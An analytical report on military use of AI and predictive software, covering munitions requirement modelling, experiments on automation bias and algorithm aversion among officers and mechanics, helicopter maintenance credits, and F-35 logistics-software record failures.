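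One sentence in the instructions may determine whether a simulated war ends in a week or turns nuclear. Force planners should therefore publish the instructions with the requirement, at least within the ministry, and check how much rewording them changes the result.

### Can a machine correct an official requirement?

A machine can correct the arithmetic. GAO's *DOD Munitions*, published in November 2026, found that the Pentagon doesn't regularly reconcile its central munitions data with the services' own records. If one record lists 900 interceptors and another lists 750 because 150 are awaiting repair, the shortfall in the earlier example is either 600 or 750. Simple database software can flag that difference. A language model could help find contradictions in prose, such as one plan in which ships reload at a port and another in which the enemy has already destroyed it.

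Software can also identify which assumptions affect an estimate most. In the interceptor example, an analyst could report that the estimate changes by 600 interceptors if defenders fire three at each target instead of two. The service could then spend money on live tests of how many shots a target needs. That would be more useful than arguing over whether the official figure should be 1,500 or 1,520.

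However, a better calculation may not change what a service buys. GAO found that the Pentagon has no overarching plan linking munitions production and funding to its requirements. For example, the Army increased production of 155 mm artillery shells because of shortages that US support for allies had made worse, not because of the total requirement. In *Defense Management* (October 2002), GAO had already criticised the weak link between commanders' needs and the services' purchases.

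Checking whether the requirement itself is right is much harder. A maintenance model can make thousands of predictions a year, and mechanics can check them by inspecting the parts. A force plan may concern a single war ten years away, which the force is supposed to deter. If the war never happens, nobody learns whether the stocks would have been enough, or whether smaller ones would have deterred the enemy just as well.

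Even a war gives only one result to check a model's forecast against. If a model estimates a 10 percent chance of running out of interceptors and they run out, the estimate may still have been right. Analysts would need many similar wars to check it, and both sides change their weapons and tactics between wars.

Analysts can still use recent wars to test parts of a model, much as they can use past exercises to test supply software. They could have several models predict munitions use in the first seven weeks of the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026, and compare the results with the services' own pre-war estimates. Any language models would have to be trained before the war, because the training data of later ones may include how many missiles the United States fired. A good score would support a model's estimates of daily munitions use against Iran, but would be much weaker evidence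 for its estimates of a naval war with China.

Supporters of AI can reply, as they can about plans for current operations, that people lack the same data. League and Dawson note that most human wargames also have few runs and uncontrolled variables, and that games push players towards action. The Patriot goal also suggests how much an official figure can change. So an official requirement doesn't deserve special trust just because experienced officers produced it.

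But this reply doesn't show that the machine's figure is more accurate. It is a reason to compare machine and human estimates of anything planners can check within a year or two, such as monthly use, production rates and shots per target, and to use several models and several human teams. A thousand runs of one model may all repeat the same mistaken idea about the enemy. Human experts who attended the same staff college may share mistaken ideas too, though they will probably disagree more than runs of one model do.

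Even with better data, a government would have to decide how much risk to accept. Suppose simulations correctly predict that a war would use 1,200 interceptors on average, and that the number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 300. About 1,580 interceptors would be enough in 90 percent of wars, and about 1,900 in 99 percent. The extra 320 would cost about $1.3 billion. Software can calculate that cost, but the government has to judge whether the added protection is worth more than whatever else the money could buy.

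American leaders already make such choices. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, another research group, told Defense News that arms shipments abroad were probably bringing US stocks close to the minimum for several simultaneous ground wars (*Soaring US munitions demand strains support for Israel, Ukraine, Taiwan*, 2024). He said stocks might already be too low for two wars, depending on how leaders had chosen to manage risk, but that leaders would not let them fall below what they would need for one.

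## Do commanders and mechanics rely on AI advice too much or too little?

Commanders and mechanics do both, but the public evidence more often shows them relying on AI advice too little. In one experiment, AI advice made no measurable difference to trainee officers' decisions, and the US services report that mechanics are reluctant to act on predicted failures. The experiments mostly involve recognising targets, so the evidence on mechanics comes mainly from officials' accounts. Ignoring an alert isn't always a mistake, because some of the software was wrong.

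### Two opposite errors

Automation bias, or following a machine's advice against the evidence, can lead to two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is acting on bad advice, such as when a mechanic replaces a sound gearbox because of a false alert. An error of omission is failing to act because the software gave no warning, such as when a mechanic hears a pump grinding but leaves it alone because the screen shows no fault.

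Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is rejecting a machine's advice even though the advice is more accurate than the alternative. Calibrated reliance is following advice when it is likely to be right and overriding it when it is not.

Air defence has produced deadly examples of both too much and too little reliance on automation. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew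 rejected the identification under extreme stress.

### When a person and an adviser disagree

Suppose a mechanic and an AI adviser each judge whether 100 pumps are failing. The adviser is right 90 percent of the time and the mechanic 80 percent, and their errors are independent. On average, both judge 72 pumps correctly (0.9 × 0.8 × 100) and both misjudge two. They disagree on the other 26, of which the adviser judges 18 correctly and the mechanic eight.

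| What the mechanic does when they disagree | Right answers from the adviser's 18 | Right answers from the mechanic's 8 | Total right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always overrides | 0 | 8 | 80 |
| Always follows | 18 | 0 | 90 |
| Overrides 6 of the 18 and 6 of the 8 | 12 | 6 | 90 |
| Overrides 2 of the 18 and 6 of the 8 | 16 | 6 | 94 |
| Overrides only the 8 | 18 | 8 | 98 |

Always following the adviser raises the mechanic's accuracy from 80 to 90 percent. Overriding it improves on that only if the mechanic can recognise the eight cases where the adviser is wrong. A mechanic who catches six of them but also rejects six correct answers does no better than one who always follows the adviser.

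If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, an override is worthwhile when the mechanic is more likely than not to be right about that particular pump. Information the software lacks, such as that a colleague refitted the pump yesterday, can justify an override, but general confidence in one's own experience can't, because it applies equally to all 26 pumps.

The mechanic has even less reason to override the adviser if both tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they rely on the same faulty gauge. If each is as accurate overall as before, they might disagree about only 14 pumps, and the adviser would be right about 12 of those. They would also agree on the wrong answer for eight pumps, where no disagreement would prompt anyone to check.

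To tell over-reliance from under-reliance, an experimenter records a person's first answer, shows the advice, and then records the final answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only the cases where the first answer differs from the software's, which makes sense because someone who already had the right answer didn't need the advice. Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice the person switches to, and under-reliance is the share of correct advice the person refuses. In the table's middle row, the mechanic's over-reliance is 25 percent (2 of 8) and under-reliance is 33 percent (6 of 18).

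### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify partly hidden aircraft as friendly or enemy within seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether each recommendation was right.

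People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that they become aware of its limits as they learn more.

These figures count all switches, including those to the right answer, so they don't measure automation bias alone. The figure for the most knowledgeable participants comes from only 25 people, who answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The average participant got 2.65 of five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and so had little basis for judging the advice.

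In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft's shape against a guide, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the survey group in 9.0 percent. In only the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent after adjusting for differences between the groups.

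The researchers suggest that military education may explain the cadets' better performance, but the study can't establish this because the surveys took place three years apart and people who choose West Point differ from other students in many ways. Background in AI had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for the other differences, so a course on how AI works may not be the reason the cadets did better.

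The study also reports algorithm aversion in 44.4 percent of the cadets' trials, which would make it by far the more common error, but that figure is probably much too high. According to the paper, the count covers cases where the AI contradicted a cadet's first answer. But it includes 516 trials, close to the expected total of 524 easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets, five easy rounds each, AI advice in four of the nine conditions). The count therefore seems to include cadets who already had the right answer and kept it.

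Rejecting the advice was also a good policy in this experiment. About half of the advice was wrong, while the cadets got 77 percent of their practice rounds right. If they did equally well in the timed rounds, their own answer was right in 77 percent of disagreements. The cadets had no way of knowing this, but a test of algorithm aversion requires an adviser more accurate than the participants. They also switched their answers about as often after advice from a human analyst (6.1 percent) as after advice from AI (6.5 percent), so any reluctance seems to have applied to advice in general.

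### Whether to shoot

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee played the gunner of a remote weapon and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip a stranger approached friendly troops, sometimes with a gun and sometimes with a camera or phone, and the trainee decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those AI recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong.

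Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference, although the trainees had room to improve. For one set of clips, the published estimates imply that they made the right decision about 93 percent of the time when the stranger held a rifle, but only about 29 percent when the stranger held a camera.

The researchers warned the trainees that the labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. People may also prefer to rely on what they see themselves. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Even its most precise estimate does not rule out that correct labels raise the chance of a right decision from 70 to about 78 percent.

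People may be more reluctant to follow AI when a mistake could kill civilians. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes the summary of a study that found strong algorithm aversion in military decisions, especially when the risk of collateral damage was high. Some of that reluctance may be sensible. If a wrongful strike is ten times as bad as a missed opportunity, an officer should strike only when more than 91 percent sure (10 ÷ 11). An officer who rejects a strike recommendation that is 90 percent likely to be right therefore isn't showing bias.

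### What officers say they trust

For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate likely future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated how much they trusted it. Features such as precision and the number of civilian casualties varied at random across the descriptions. According to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, nearly 100 officers gave usable responses.

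On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people kept some control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Trust fell to 0.47 when the technology caused the most civilian casualties. International regulation raised trust, but adoption of the technology by China or Russia made little difference.

Lushenko later gave the survey to nearly 500 students in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. The students trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly those that contributed most to the mission.

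None of these participants received advice from AI, so the surveys can't show who would have followed a bad recommendation. The sample of senior officers is also too small and unrepresentative to support conclusions about the US military as a whole, and attitudes to a hypothetical weapon may be a poor guide to attitudes to a prompt to change a pump.

Stated trust in AI may be a poor guide to behaviour. In the West Point data, cadets averaged 0.61 on a general scale of trust in AI and the public 0.59, yet the public followed wrong advice more than twice as often. Officers may also use tools they distrust. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers can approve these technologies without trusting them.

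Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. To judge whether mechanics use a tool well, a service should compare the alerts they acted on with what inspectors then found, rather than survey mechanics on whether they like the tool.

### The crew of the USS *Mason*

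The Navy's trial on the destroyer USS *Mason* is the best public case of a maintenance crew changing how it responded to alerts. The crew ignored the first version, which was faulty, so the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew for a second demonstration. Navy officials told GAO that the crew then acted on more of the alerts. As of June 2022, the Navy had not evaluated how any other ship's crew responded to such alerts.

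The crew's first response was partly reasonable. Each false alert can take hours that a ship's mechanics need for other repairs, and false alarms can outnumber real faults even when a model is fairly good. Rejecting advice counts as algorithm aversion only if the advice is better than the alternative, and nobody has published evidence that the first version's advice was better. But if the crew could have checked some of the prompts quickly, ignoring those was probably a mistake.

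The second demonstration is encouraging, but GAO gives no figures, and acting on more prompts is not necessarily an improvement. Suppose the software produced 40 prompts, 30 of them right, and the crew acted on 28. If they had picked the 28 at random, about 21 would have been right. If 27 were right, the crew had learned to tell good prompts from bad ones, but if only 21 were, they were following more prompts without judging them any better.

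The Navy also corrected the software and coached the crew at the same time, so its result doesn't show the effect of each. The Navy could separate the two effects by giving the corrected software to several ships and coaching only half of the crews, chosen at random.

Officials from all four services told GAO that overburdened mechanics hesitate to work on equipment that isn't broken yet. The backlog of broken equipment is part of the reason, and fear of blame may be another. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than equally harmful action. A mechanic may therefore expect more blame for damaging a seal while opening a working gearbox than for leaving the gearbox alone until it fails, when the mechanic can say it wasn't yet due for replacement.

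Neither reason has much to do with algorithms. A service could test this by having experienced inspectors deliver some of the same warnings in person. If mechanics ignored those too, better software wouldn't help much, and the service would do better to give them more time or protect them from blame.

The same officials said mechanics were reluctant to change preventive maintenance schedules without understanding why. This reluctance is more clearly useful, especially when software recommends less maintenance, because skipping a necessary inspection could lead to the loss of an aircraft, while an unnecessary one may waste an hour.

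### Which remedies work

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) draws on accidents involving air defence, airliners and Tesla's Autopilot to recommend training, better design and better procedures. Experiments support some specific measures better than others.

Explanations of AI advice have mixed results. The study that Schneier on Security quotes found that they reduced algorithm aversion and led people to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully. But Raees and Papangelis report that two common kinds, those that show similar examples and those that show which inputs mattered most, had no effect on appropriate reliance. They add that researchers have often found that explanations cause over-reliance. *Engaging with AI* (2025) also found no significant benefit from written explanations.

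These findings may be compatible, because an explanation that makes all advice more persuasive will reduce aversion while increasing automation bias. Explanations should help more if a mechanic can check them. For example, a mechanic can take a measurement to check that "vibration at the rear bearing has doubled since March", but not that "sensor 14 contributed 38 percent of the risk score".

Displaying the software's confidence should help in theory. Suppose the adviser in the pump example is 97 percent sure of 80 answers and 62 percent sure of the other 20, and both figures are accurate. A mechanic who is right 80 percent of the time in both groups should follow the adviser on the 80 pumps and ignore it on the 20. The mechanic would then get about 94 answers right on average, compared with 90 from always following the adviser. Yet Raees and Papangelis list displays of the AI's uncertainty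 among the measures that had no effect. One likely reason is that few people know their own accuracy well enough to make the comparison.

Information about testing may be easier to use. The West Point cadets switched 8.5 percent of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when they described it as still undergoing testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. The descriptions were unrelated to whether the advice was right, so heeding them didn't make the cadets more accurate. A service could make such information useful by publishing real test results.

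A system can also show its track record, for example that mechanics confirmed 31 of the last 40 alerts for a certain pump. The direct evidence that this helps is weak. In *Engaging with AI*, people who saw performance data were slightly worse at matching their reliance to the quality of the advice, though the difference was not statistically significant. A very good record can also make people less careful. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

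A poor first impression also worsens reliance, according to Raees and Papangelis. The Navy might therefore have avoided some of the *Mason* crew's scepticism by running the algorithms in the background and correcting them before showing anyone a prompt.

The *Mason* and West Point results on training are promising, but neither isolates the effect of training. A better trial would randomly assign half of a group of mechanics to practise on cases with known answers, including some where the software is wrong. All the mechanics would then diagnose new cases, and the researchers would measure both over-reliance and under-reliance. If they measured only over-reliance, a course that taught mechanics to reject all advice could look successful.

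Making people think before they accept advice has the best support. Raees and Papangelis report positive effects from second opinions and from "cognitive forcing", which includes asking people for their own answer first. In *Engaging with AI*, users' reliance improved significantly when the software asked them questions. But only one or two experiments support each of these measures, and 20 of the 22 experiments in the review used people without relevant expertise.

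An Army brigade tried something similar in planning during an exercise in Louisiana, according to an account by three of its staff officers published by the Modern War Institute. The staff first talked through the plan, and an AI tool then turned the transcript into a draft order in 30 minutes. The brigade produced three complete orders this way, each in about 23 hours. The staff could check the draft against its own view of the plan, but the account does not test whether the orders were better.

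If answering before seeing the advice reduces automation bias, most experiments will underestimate how common the bias is in ordinary use, because they ask for an answer first. A commander who opens a screen and finds a finished plan has no earlier answer to compare it with. The West Point experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it. These errors may matter more in maintenance. A model like the one described earlier, which misses 4 of 20 failing pumps, is dangerous if mechanics stop checking for faults themselves.

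### Time pressure, rank and fading skills

People under heavy pressure have little time to form their own view. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes "accept-and-forget thinking", in which leaders quickly accept a system's output and move on without checking it.

Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers about 3.4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds varied both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure. None of these experiments reproduced the exhaustion and fear of combat. A headquarters could require an independent judgement only for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as a strike, and let staff accept a suggested truck route immediately.

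These experiments tested people individually, but in a group, rank could make both errors worse. If a colonel praises the software's plan at the start of a meeting, a captain who has spotted a mistake may keep quiet. The colonel could instead ask everyone to write down an assessment before seeing the plan.

Orders can also cause over-reliance, even when no individual is biased. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the senior people who set those procedures are at fault. If the *Mason*'s captain had ordered the crew to act on every prompt in the first demonstration, they would have had a perfect response rate but wasted time on false alerts.

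People who rely on software for years may also lose the skill they need to correct it. If the mechanic's accuracy in the pump example fell from 80 to 60 percent for lack of practice, the mechanic and the software would disagree about 42 pumps instead of 26. The mechanic would be right about only six of the 42, or 14 percent, compared with 31 percent before, so an override would be less likely to be correct.

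Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, expects that with AI, commanders and staffs will spend less time assembling information and more time judging what it means and how uncertain it is. But assembling reports is probably one of the ways junior officers learn which units' figures are unreliable. Dobos and colleagues raise a related worry about "moral deskilling", the gradual loss of the ability to make ethical decisions under pressure.

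These losses are plausible, but none of the experiments followed people long enough to measure them. Delaporte (2026), in *Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence*, argues for building "cognitive resilience" into military training. One way to do this for mechanics would be to have them diagnose a few machines each month without the software, then compare their diagnoses with what inspectors find. Falling scores would indicate that the mechanics need more practice, and the results would also show whose overrides deserve the most weight.

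## When may a machine's judgement replace an official requirement?

A machine's judgement may replace an official requirement once the requirement's owner has formally agreed to the replacement. In military aviation, the engineers responsible for airworthiness can approve a maintenance credit for one monitoring method on one part, after examining evidence that the method works. No published procedure for readiness ratings, stock levels or force plans seems to require as much evidence. People also set requirements aside without such approval, as F-35 squadrons did when maintenance software wrongly marked their aircraft as unfit to fly.

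### How a helicopter bearing earns a credit

The US Army explains its approach in a handbook called ADS-79. Army authors Cruce and Lewis (2010) wrote in *Aeronautical Design Standard 79-A Handbook* that the Army had spent over ten years and hundreds of millions of dollars refining it. The Army's *ADS-79A-HDBK, Aeronautical Design Standard* (2009) covers the testing of the whole monitoring system, including sensors, recorders, signal-processing software and data standards. The whole system needs testing because even a good algorithm is no use if the recorder loses half the flight's data. The Army's later *ADS-79D-HDBK, Aeronautical Design Standard* (2013) offers proven methods but lets engineers propose others.

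The US Federal Aviation Administration gives similar guidance for civil helicopters in advisory circular AC 29-2C. The evidence needed depends on how serious the consequences could be if the monitoring system is wrong.

Suppose mechanics must replace a gearbox bearing every 500 flying hours, and engineers want to leave it in place until a vibration sensor detects damage. (The figures in this example are invented.)

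Engineers begin by defining the failure precisely, because a bearing can fail in several ways and a sensor may detect only some of them. They might choose pitting on the outer ring, which sheds metal until the bearing seizes. If a seized bearing can bring down the helicopter, the proof has to be strong.

Next they show that the sensor can detect this damage. Each roller strikes the pit as it passes, which produces vibration at a frequency that engineers can calculate:

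*f* = (*n* ÷ 2) × *s* × (1 − *d* ÷ *D*)

Here *n* is the number of rollers, *s* the shaft's speed in turns per second, *d* the diameter of a roller and *D* the diameter of the circle on which the rollers sit. The formula is for a bearing whose rollers meet the rings squarely. With ten rollers, 100 turns a second and *d* one-fifth of *D*, the frequency is 400 strikes a second. The engineers then check that the sensor can detect this signal above the gearbox noise.

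Engineers validate the fault-detection software on bearings whose condition they know. Some come from helicopters in service, but real failures are scarce, so the engineers deliberately damage others. If the software detects the damage in all 29 damaged bearings tested, we can be 95 percent confident that it catches at least 90 percent of such faults. To show with the same confidence that it catches at least 99 percent, it would have to detect 299 in a row. The engineers also need undamaged bearings to measure how often the software raises false alarms.

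The margin comes from how long a damaged bearing keeps working. Suppose every bearing in the tests ran for at least 80 hours after the damage became detectable. If crews download the data every 10 hours and may fly for another 20 after an alert, a damaged bearing could run for up to 30 hours. The other 50 hours allow for harder flying and for bearings that fail faster than any in the tests.

An airworthiness authority then decides, which for Army aircraft has been the Aviation Engineering Directorate (Maneice, 2015, *New standard aviation handbook up for review*). A careful approval would name the part, the aircraft type and the software version. The civil guidance also provides for a controlled introduction, in which operators can run the new method alongside the old one before relying on it.

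Monitoring continues after approval. Mechanics send removed bearings for teardown, and engineers compare the findings with the alerts. A software update should prompt a new check, because updates can break things that used to work. For example, in *F-35 Lightning II*, its review of fiscal year 2025, the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) says testers filed 17 deficiency reports on one version of the fighter's own software, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions.

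### Why removing an inspection takes more proof than adding one

A sensor that makes a helicopter safer when added to a scheduled inspection can make it more dangerous when it replaces the inspection. Suppose the inspection catches 90 of every 100 faults, the sensor catches 80, and they miss faults independently of each other. Ten faults in 100 escape the inspection alone. Adding the sensor reduces that to two, but replacing the inspection with the sensor raises it to 20.

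A sensor that caught only half the faults would still be useful as an addition, since it would cut the misses from ten to five. The main drawback would be time spent on false alarms. A service can therefore approve extra inspections on weak evidence and learn from the results.

Extending an interval is harder because parts wear out. For some parts, the chance of failing by a given age grows roughly with the cube of that age. If 0.1 percent of such bearings fail before 500 hours, about 0.8 percent will fail before 1,000. Doubling the interval from 500 to 1,000 hours then raises the failure rate from two to eight per million flying hours. To keep the risk unchanged, the monitoring has to catch at least three-quarters of the failures in time. To show this with 95 percent confidence, it has to detect 11 out of 11 faults, or 17 out of 18.

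The existing rule also prevents engineers from seeing how the bearing behaves after 500 hours. They can find out by extending the interval in steps. They might let a few aircraft run to 550 hours, take those bearings apart, and go on to 600 only if the wear is as expected.

Some changes to maintenance timing need no forecast. Army officials told GAO that pilots often round up their flying hours to meet training standards, which brings maintenance forward. If every two-hour flight is logged as 2.1 hours, a part due for removal at 500 hours comes off after about 476 actual hours. Recorders on the aircraft can correct this. But engineers should first check whether they set the interval using logged hours, because if they did, the correction would remove a small hidden margin that the rounding has provided.

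By 2022, the services had changed the maintenance intervals for some aircraft components based on actual use and condition, but not for others. Officials cited caution over safety-critical systems, policy constraints and general discomfort with changing old practices. According to *Cost-Wise Readiness Enabled Through Condition Based Maintenance Plus (CBM+)*, Army aviation's intervals are often "extraordinarily conservative" because engineers set the safety margins long before the aircraft had monitoring systems.

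### Rules that block a correct forecast

A unit with a credit that changes the maintenance interval still has to obtain the part. Outside the pilot projects, units usually still have to hand in a broken part to get a replacement, a rule that also discourages hoarding. In 2022 the Air Force was working with the other services on permanent rules for ordering parts early.

A permanent exception could also give engineers evidence for a credit. Depots would have to test every part that units handed in early and report its condition, but they would be opening those parts anyway.

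Under staffing rules, a unit that saves hours can lose mechanics. The 6,100 hours that the Hawaii truck company saved in a year equal the work of about three full-time mechanics. The Army's exemption for the company was temporary, and the Navy was drafting a similar policy for its own and the Marines' aircraft mechanics. A unit that expects to lose people has a reason to hide the hours it saves, which would also make the data on whether the software works less reliable.

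Improper maintenance contributed to 49 percent of serious accidents involving Army and Marine tactical vehicles in fiscal years 2010 to 2019, according to GAO. Mechanics could use the time saved by a forecasting tool to fix this, but a service that immediately cuts their posts gives up that chance.

### The aircraft that ALIS said to ground

The F-35 fighter came with its own maintenance software, the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS). For certain parts, ALIS keeps an electronic record of their history and remaining hours. Under F-35 policy, an aircraft is clear to fly only if ALIS holds the record of every such part. The software's output was therefore an official requirement, and mechanics and commanders were the ones who questioned it.

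In GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020), users at all five F-35 bases that auditors visited said that parts records were frequently incorrect, corrupt or missing. ALIS, the aircraft's logistics system, then signalled that the aircraft should stay on the ground, often when mechanics knew that the parts were correctly fitted and safe. One base had up to 400 such problems a week during six months of 2019. The Pentagon's inspector general found that 213 of 263 spares delivered to one base in June 2018 arrived without records.

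Squadron leaders could accept the risk and fly anyway. At the base with up to 400 problems a week, they commonly cleared aircraft to fly with more than 20 faulty or missing records. Practice varied by base and type of part. One commander generally made mechanics fix the data first, but said the squadron would fly without waiting in a war.

The mechanics could see that a part was properly installed, but not how many hours a used part had left. If one in 1,000 faulty records reflected a real problem, an aircraft flying with 20 faulty records would have about a 2 percent chance of having at least one real problem. If the rate were one in 100, the chance would be about 18 percent. To learn which rate was closer to the truth, the squadrons would have had to trace each faulty record afterwards and count the real problems.

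Users worried that a squadron in the habit of ignoring ALIS might ignore a legitimate alert. Many had stopped trusting its data and kept their own records, which at one base took an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year. These records, some in Excel spreadsheets, were also risky, because someone typing figures by hand could overlook a critical one.

Estimates of the flying time lost to ALIS ranged from 0.5 to 9 percent of possible hours at individual bases. One base that put its loss at 2 percent counted 16,221 lost hours in a year, equivalent to nearly two aircraft sitting idle all year. These tallies left out cases where commanders overrode the software. Nobody had a figure for the whole fleet, partly because the programme recorded such groundings as supply or maintenance problems. But F-35s were not mission capable about 40 percent of the time that year, so even a 9 percent loss at every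 base would have accounted for less than a quarter of that time.

### New computers, old records

The Pentagon is replacing ALIS with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN). According to the magazine ADBR, ODIN computers replaced the first generation of unclassified ALIS units at ten American bases, one Italian and one British between July 2021 and January 2022. The software has taken longer. Defense Daily's *Start of F-35 ODIN Software Fielding to Squadrons Delayed Until 2025* reported that the Air Force had planned to begin fielding the software in 2023.

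The transition was still under way in 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35* (2026) describes a $47.6 million order for further work on both systems, due to finish by December. The new equipment runs ALIS software about twice as fast and fits in two cases weighing about 140 pounds together, while the old servers can weigh more than 800 pounds. The faster hardware does not correct errors in the records it processes.

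ALIS can also make an aircraft look more reliable than it is. Pilots sometimes have to restart an F-35's mission systems in flight, which could be very dangerous in combat. According to DOT&E, ALIS can't log these restarts automatically and pilots tend not to report them all, so the reliability figures don't fully reflect the problem. DOT&E wants ODIN to record them.

Records of F-35 parts remain poor. *New Report* (Losey, 2026) describes a GAO audit from November 2026 that found inaccurate and incomplete records for the worldwide pool of about 26 million spares. More than a million parts, worth $85 million, had gone missing by 2023 and were still missing in March 2026. Until the programme fixes the records, commanders will probably still have to decide which of ODIN's warnings to believe.

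### How much of the F-35's decline software can explain

GAO found in June 2026 that the F-35's mission-capable rate fell from 67 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 percent in 2025, while its fully mission capable rate fell from 38 to 25 percent. Air Force officials blamed the 2025 drop partly on late software. This was the software that runs the aircraft, not ALIS. Technology Refresh 3, an upgrade to the jet's computers, was late and unstable, and the services agreed to accept aircraft with some combat functions switched off.

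DOT&E reports that the US services had received 812 F-35s by the end of September 2025, and that none of the 158 with the new computers was ready for combat. We can use these figures to estimate the most that the upgrade could explain of the drop in availability since 2021. A rate of 44 percent across 812 aircraft means 357 were available. If all 158 new jets were unfit for the whole year, those 357 all came from the other 654, and the older fleet's rate was about 55 percent, still 12 points below the 2021 figure.

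The late upgrade therefore accounts for at most about 11 of the 23 points. Its true share is probably much smaller, because many of the 158 arrived during the year and some could fly basic training missions, which may have counted.

The timing supports the same conclusion. Chomsky's *GAO report says F-35 readiness declined in fiscal 2025 amid software issues* reports that the fully mission capable rate of the F-35A, the Air Force's version, fell from 54 percent in 2021 to 36.2 percent in 2024 and 28.5 percent in 2025. About 70 percent of that fall happened before 2025, the year for which officials cited the software.

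The programme office's review found too few spares, slow depots, corrosion and a shortage of industrial capacity. Some mechanics waited until parts ran out before ordering more, although the office had data it could have used to predict when to order. Crews also did several inspections separately when they could have combined them, which kept aircraft on the ground longer. Better use of data would have helped readiness in these two cases.

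More than half of the extra money the office wants for its 2030 readiness goal would go to parts and repair material. Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello, who runs the programme, told the Senate that the support system was built for 700 to 800 aircraft and that governments had now accepted over 1,300 (Masiello (2026), in *Statement of Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello*). ODIN may help staff track parts, but it can't make up for a support system that is too small.

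### Ratings, stocks and plans

The other official requirements also allow exceptions, but they mostly ask for an explanation instead of a test:

| Requirement | Who may depart from it | What they must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft maintenance interval | Airworthiness engineers, through a credit | Results on known faults, a safety margin and continued monitoring |
| Army readiness rating | The commander, with higher approval for larger changes | A written explanation |
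| Forecasts behind parts stocks | Planners at the services and the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) | A justification for large changes |
| Munitions requirement | Regional commanders and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | An explanation for changing the number of targets |

The supply system comes closest to a credit. DLA's managers reviewed its delivery-time model's recommendations before adopting them, and actual deliveries show within months whether the model was right. There seems to be no rule stating in advance how accurate a model must be or when DLA should stop using it.

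The Army's tiered approval process for readiness ratings was designed for commanders who disagree with a formula. It doesn't cover cases where software produces a different rating from the commander's. The Army could follow aviation's example and let a model's rating trigger an inspection once the model had matched inspectors' findings often enough. Letting the model change the rating itself would be harder to justify, since an inspection can settle the matter in a day or two.

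The F-35 contracts show the risk of agreed adjustments to an official figure. From 2020 to 2023, the programme office paid Lockheed Martin, which builds the aircraft, partly according to the fully mission capable rate. The contract let the two sides adjust the rate for delays outside the company's control. They raised it enough to earn the company a higher payment in 19 of 39 performance periods. The company received over $55 million in these fees, when the unadjusted rate would have earned it an estimated $30 million. GAO found that the reasons for the adjustments appeared valid under the contract, but the adjustments did not make more aircraft ready. A service that lets software adjust an official figure should also keep publishing the unadjusted one.

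### What current policy allows

A 2020 Pentagon instruction requires the services to monitor how predictive maintenance affects availability, safety, cost and unscheduled repairs, according to GAO. But it leaves the services to approve each maintenance interval.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 puts much more weight on speed. It treats moving too slowly as a bigger risk than imperfectly aligned AI. It also provides for a board that can waive requirements not set by law, and lists testing and certification among the possible obstacles. Most maintenance intervals are set by service rules, not law, so the board could in principle waive them. But a waiver only removes the demand for evidence, and maintainers would still need that evidence to know whether a bearing will last another 200 hours.

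Testing rules are strictest for weapons. A 2023 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, and a December 2024 manual covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems. A workshop dashboard, which isn't a weapon, may never come before the Pentagon's test office. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered that office to cut its staff by about half, which leaves fewer people to check software independently of the programmes that would field it.

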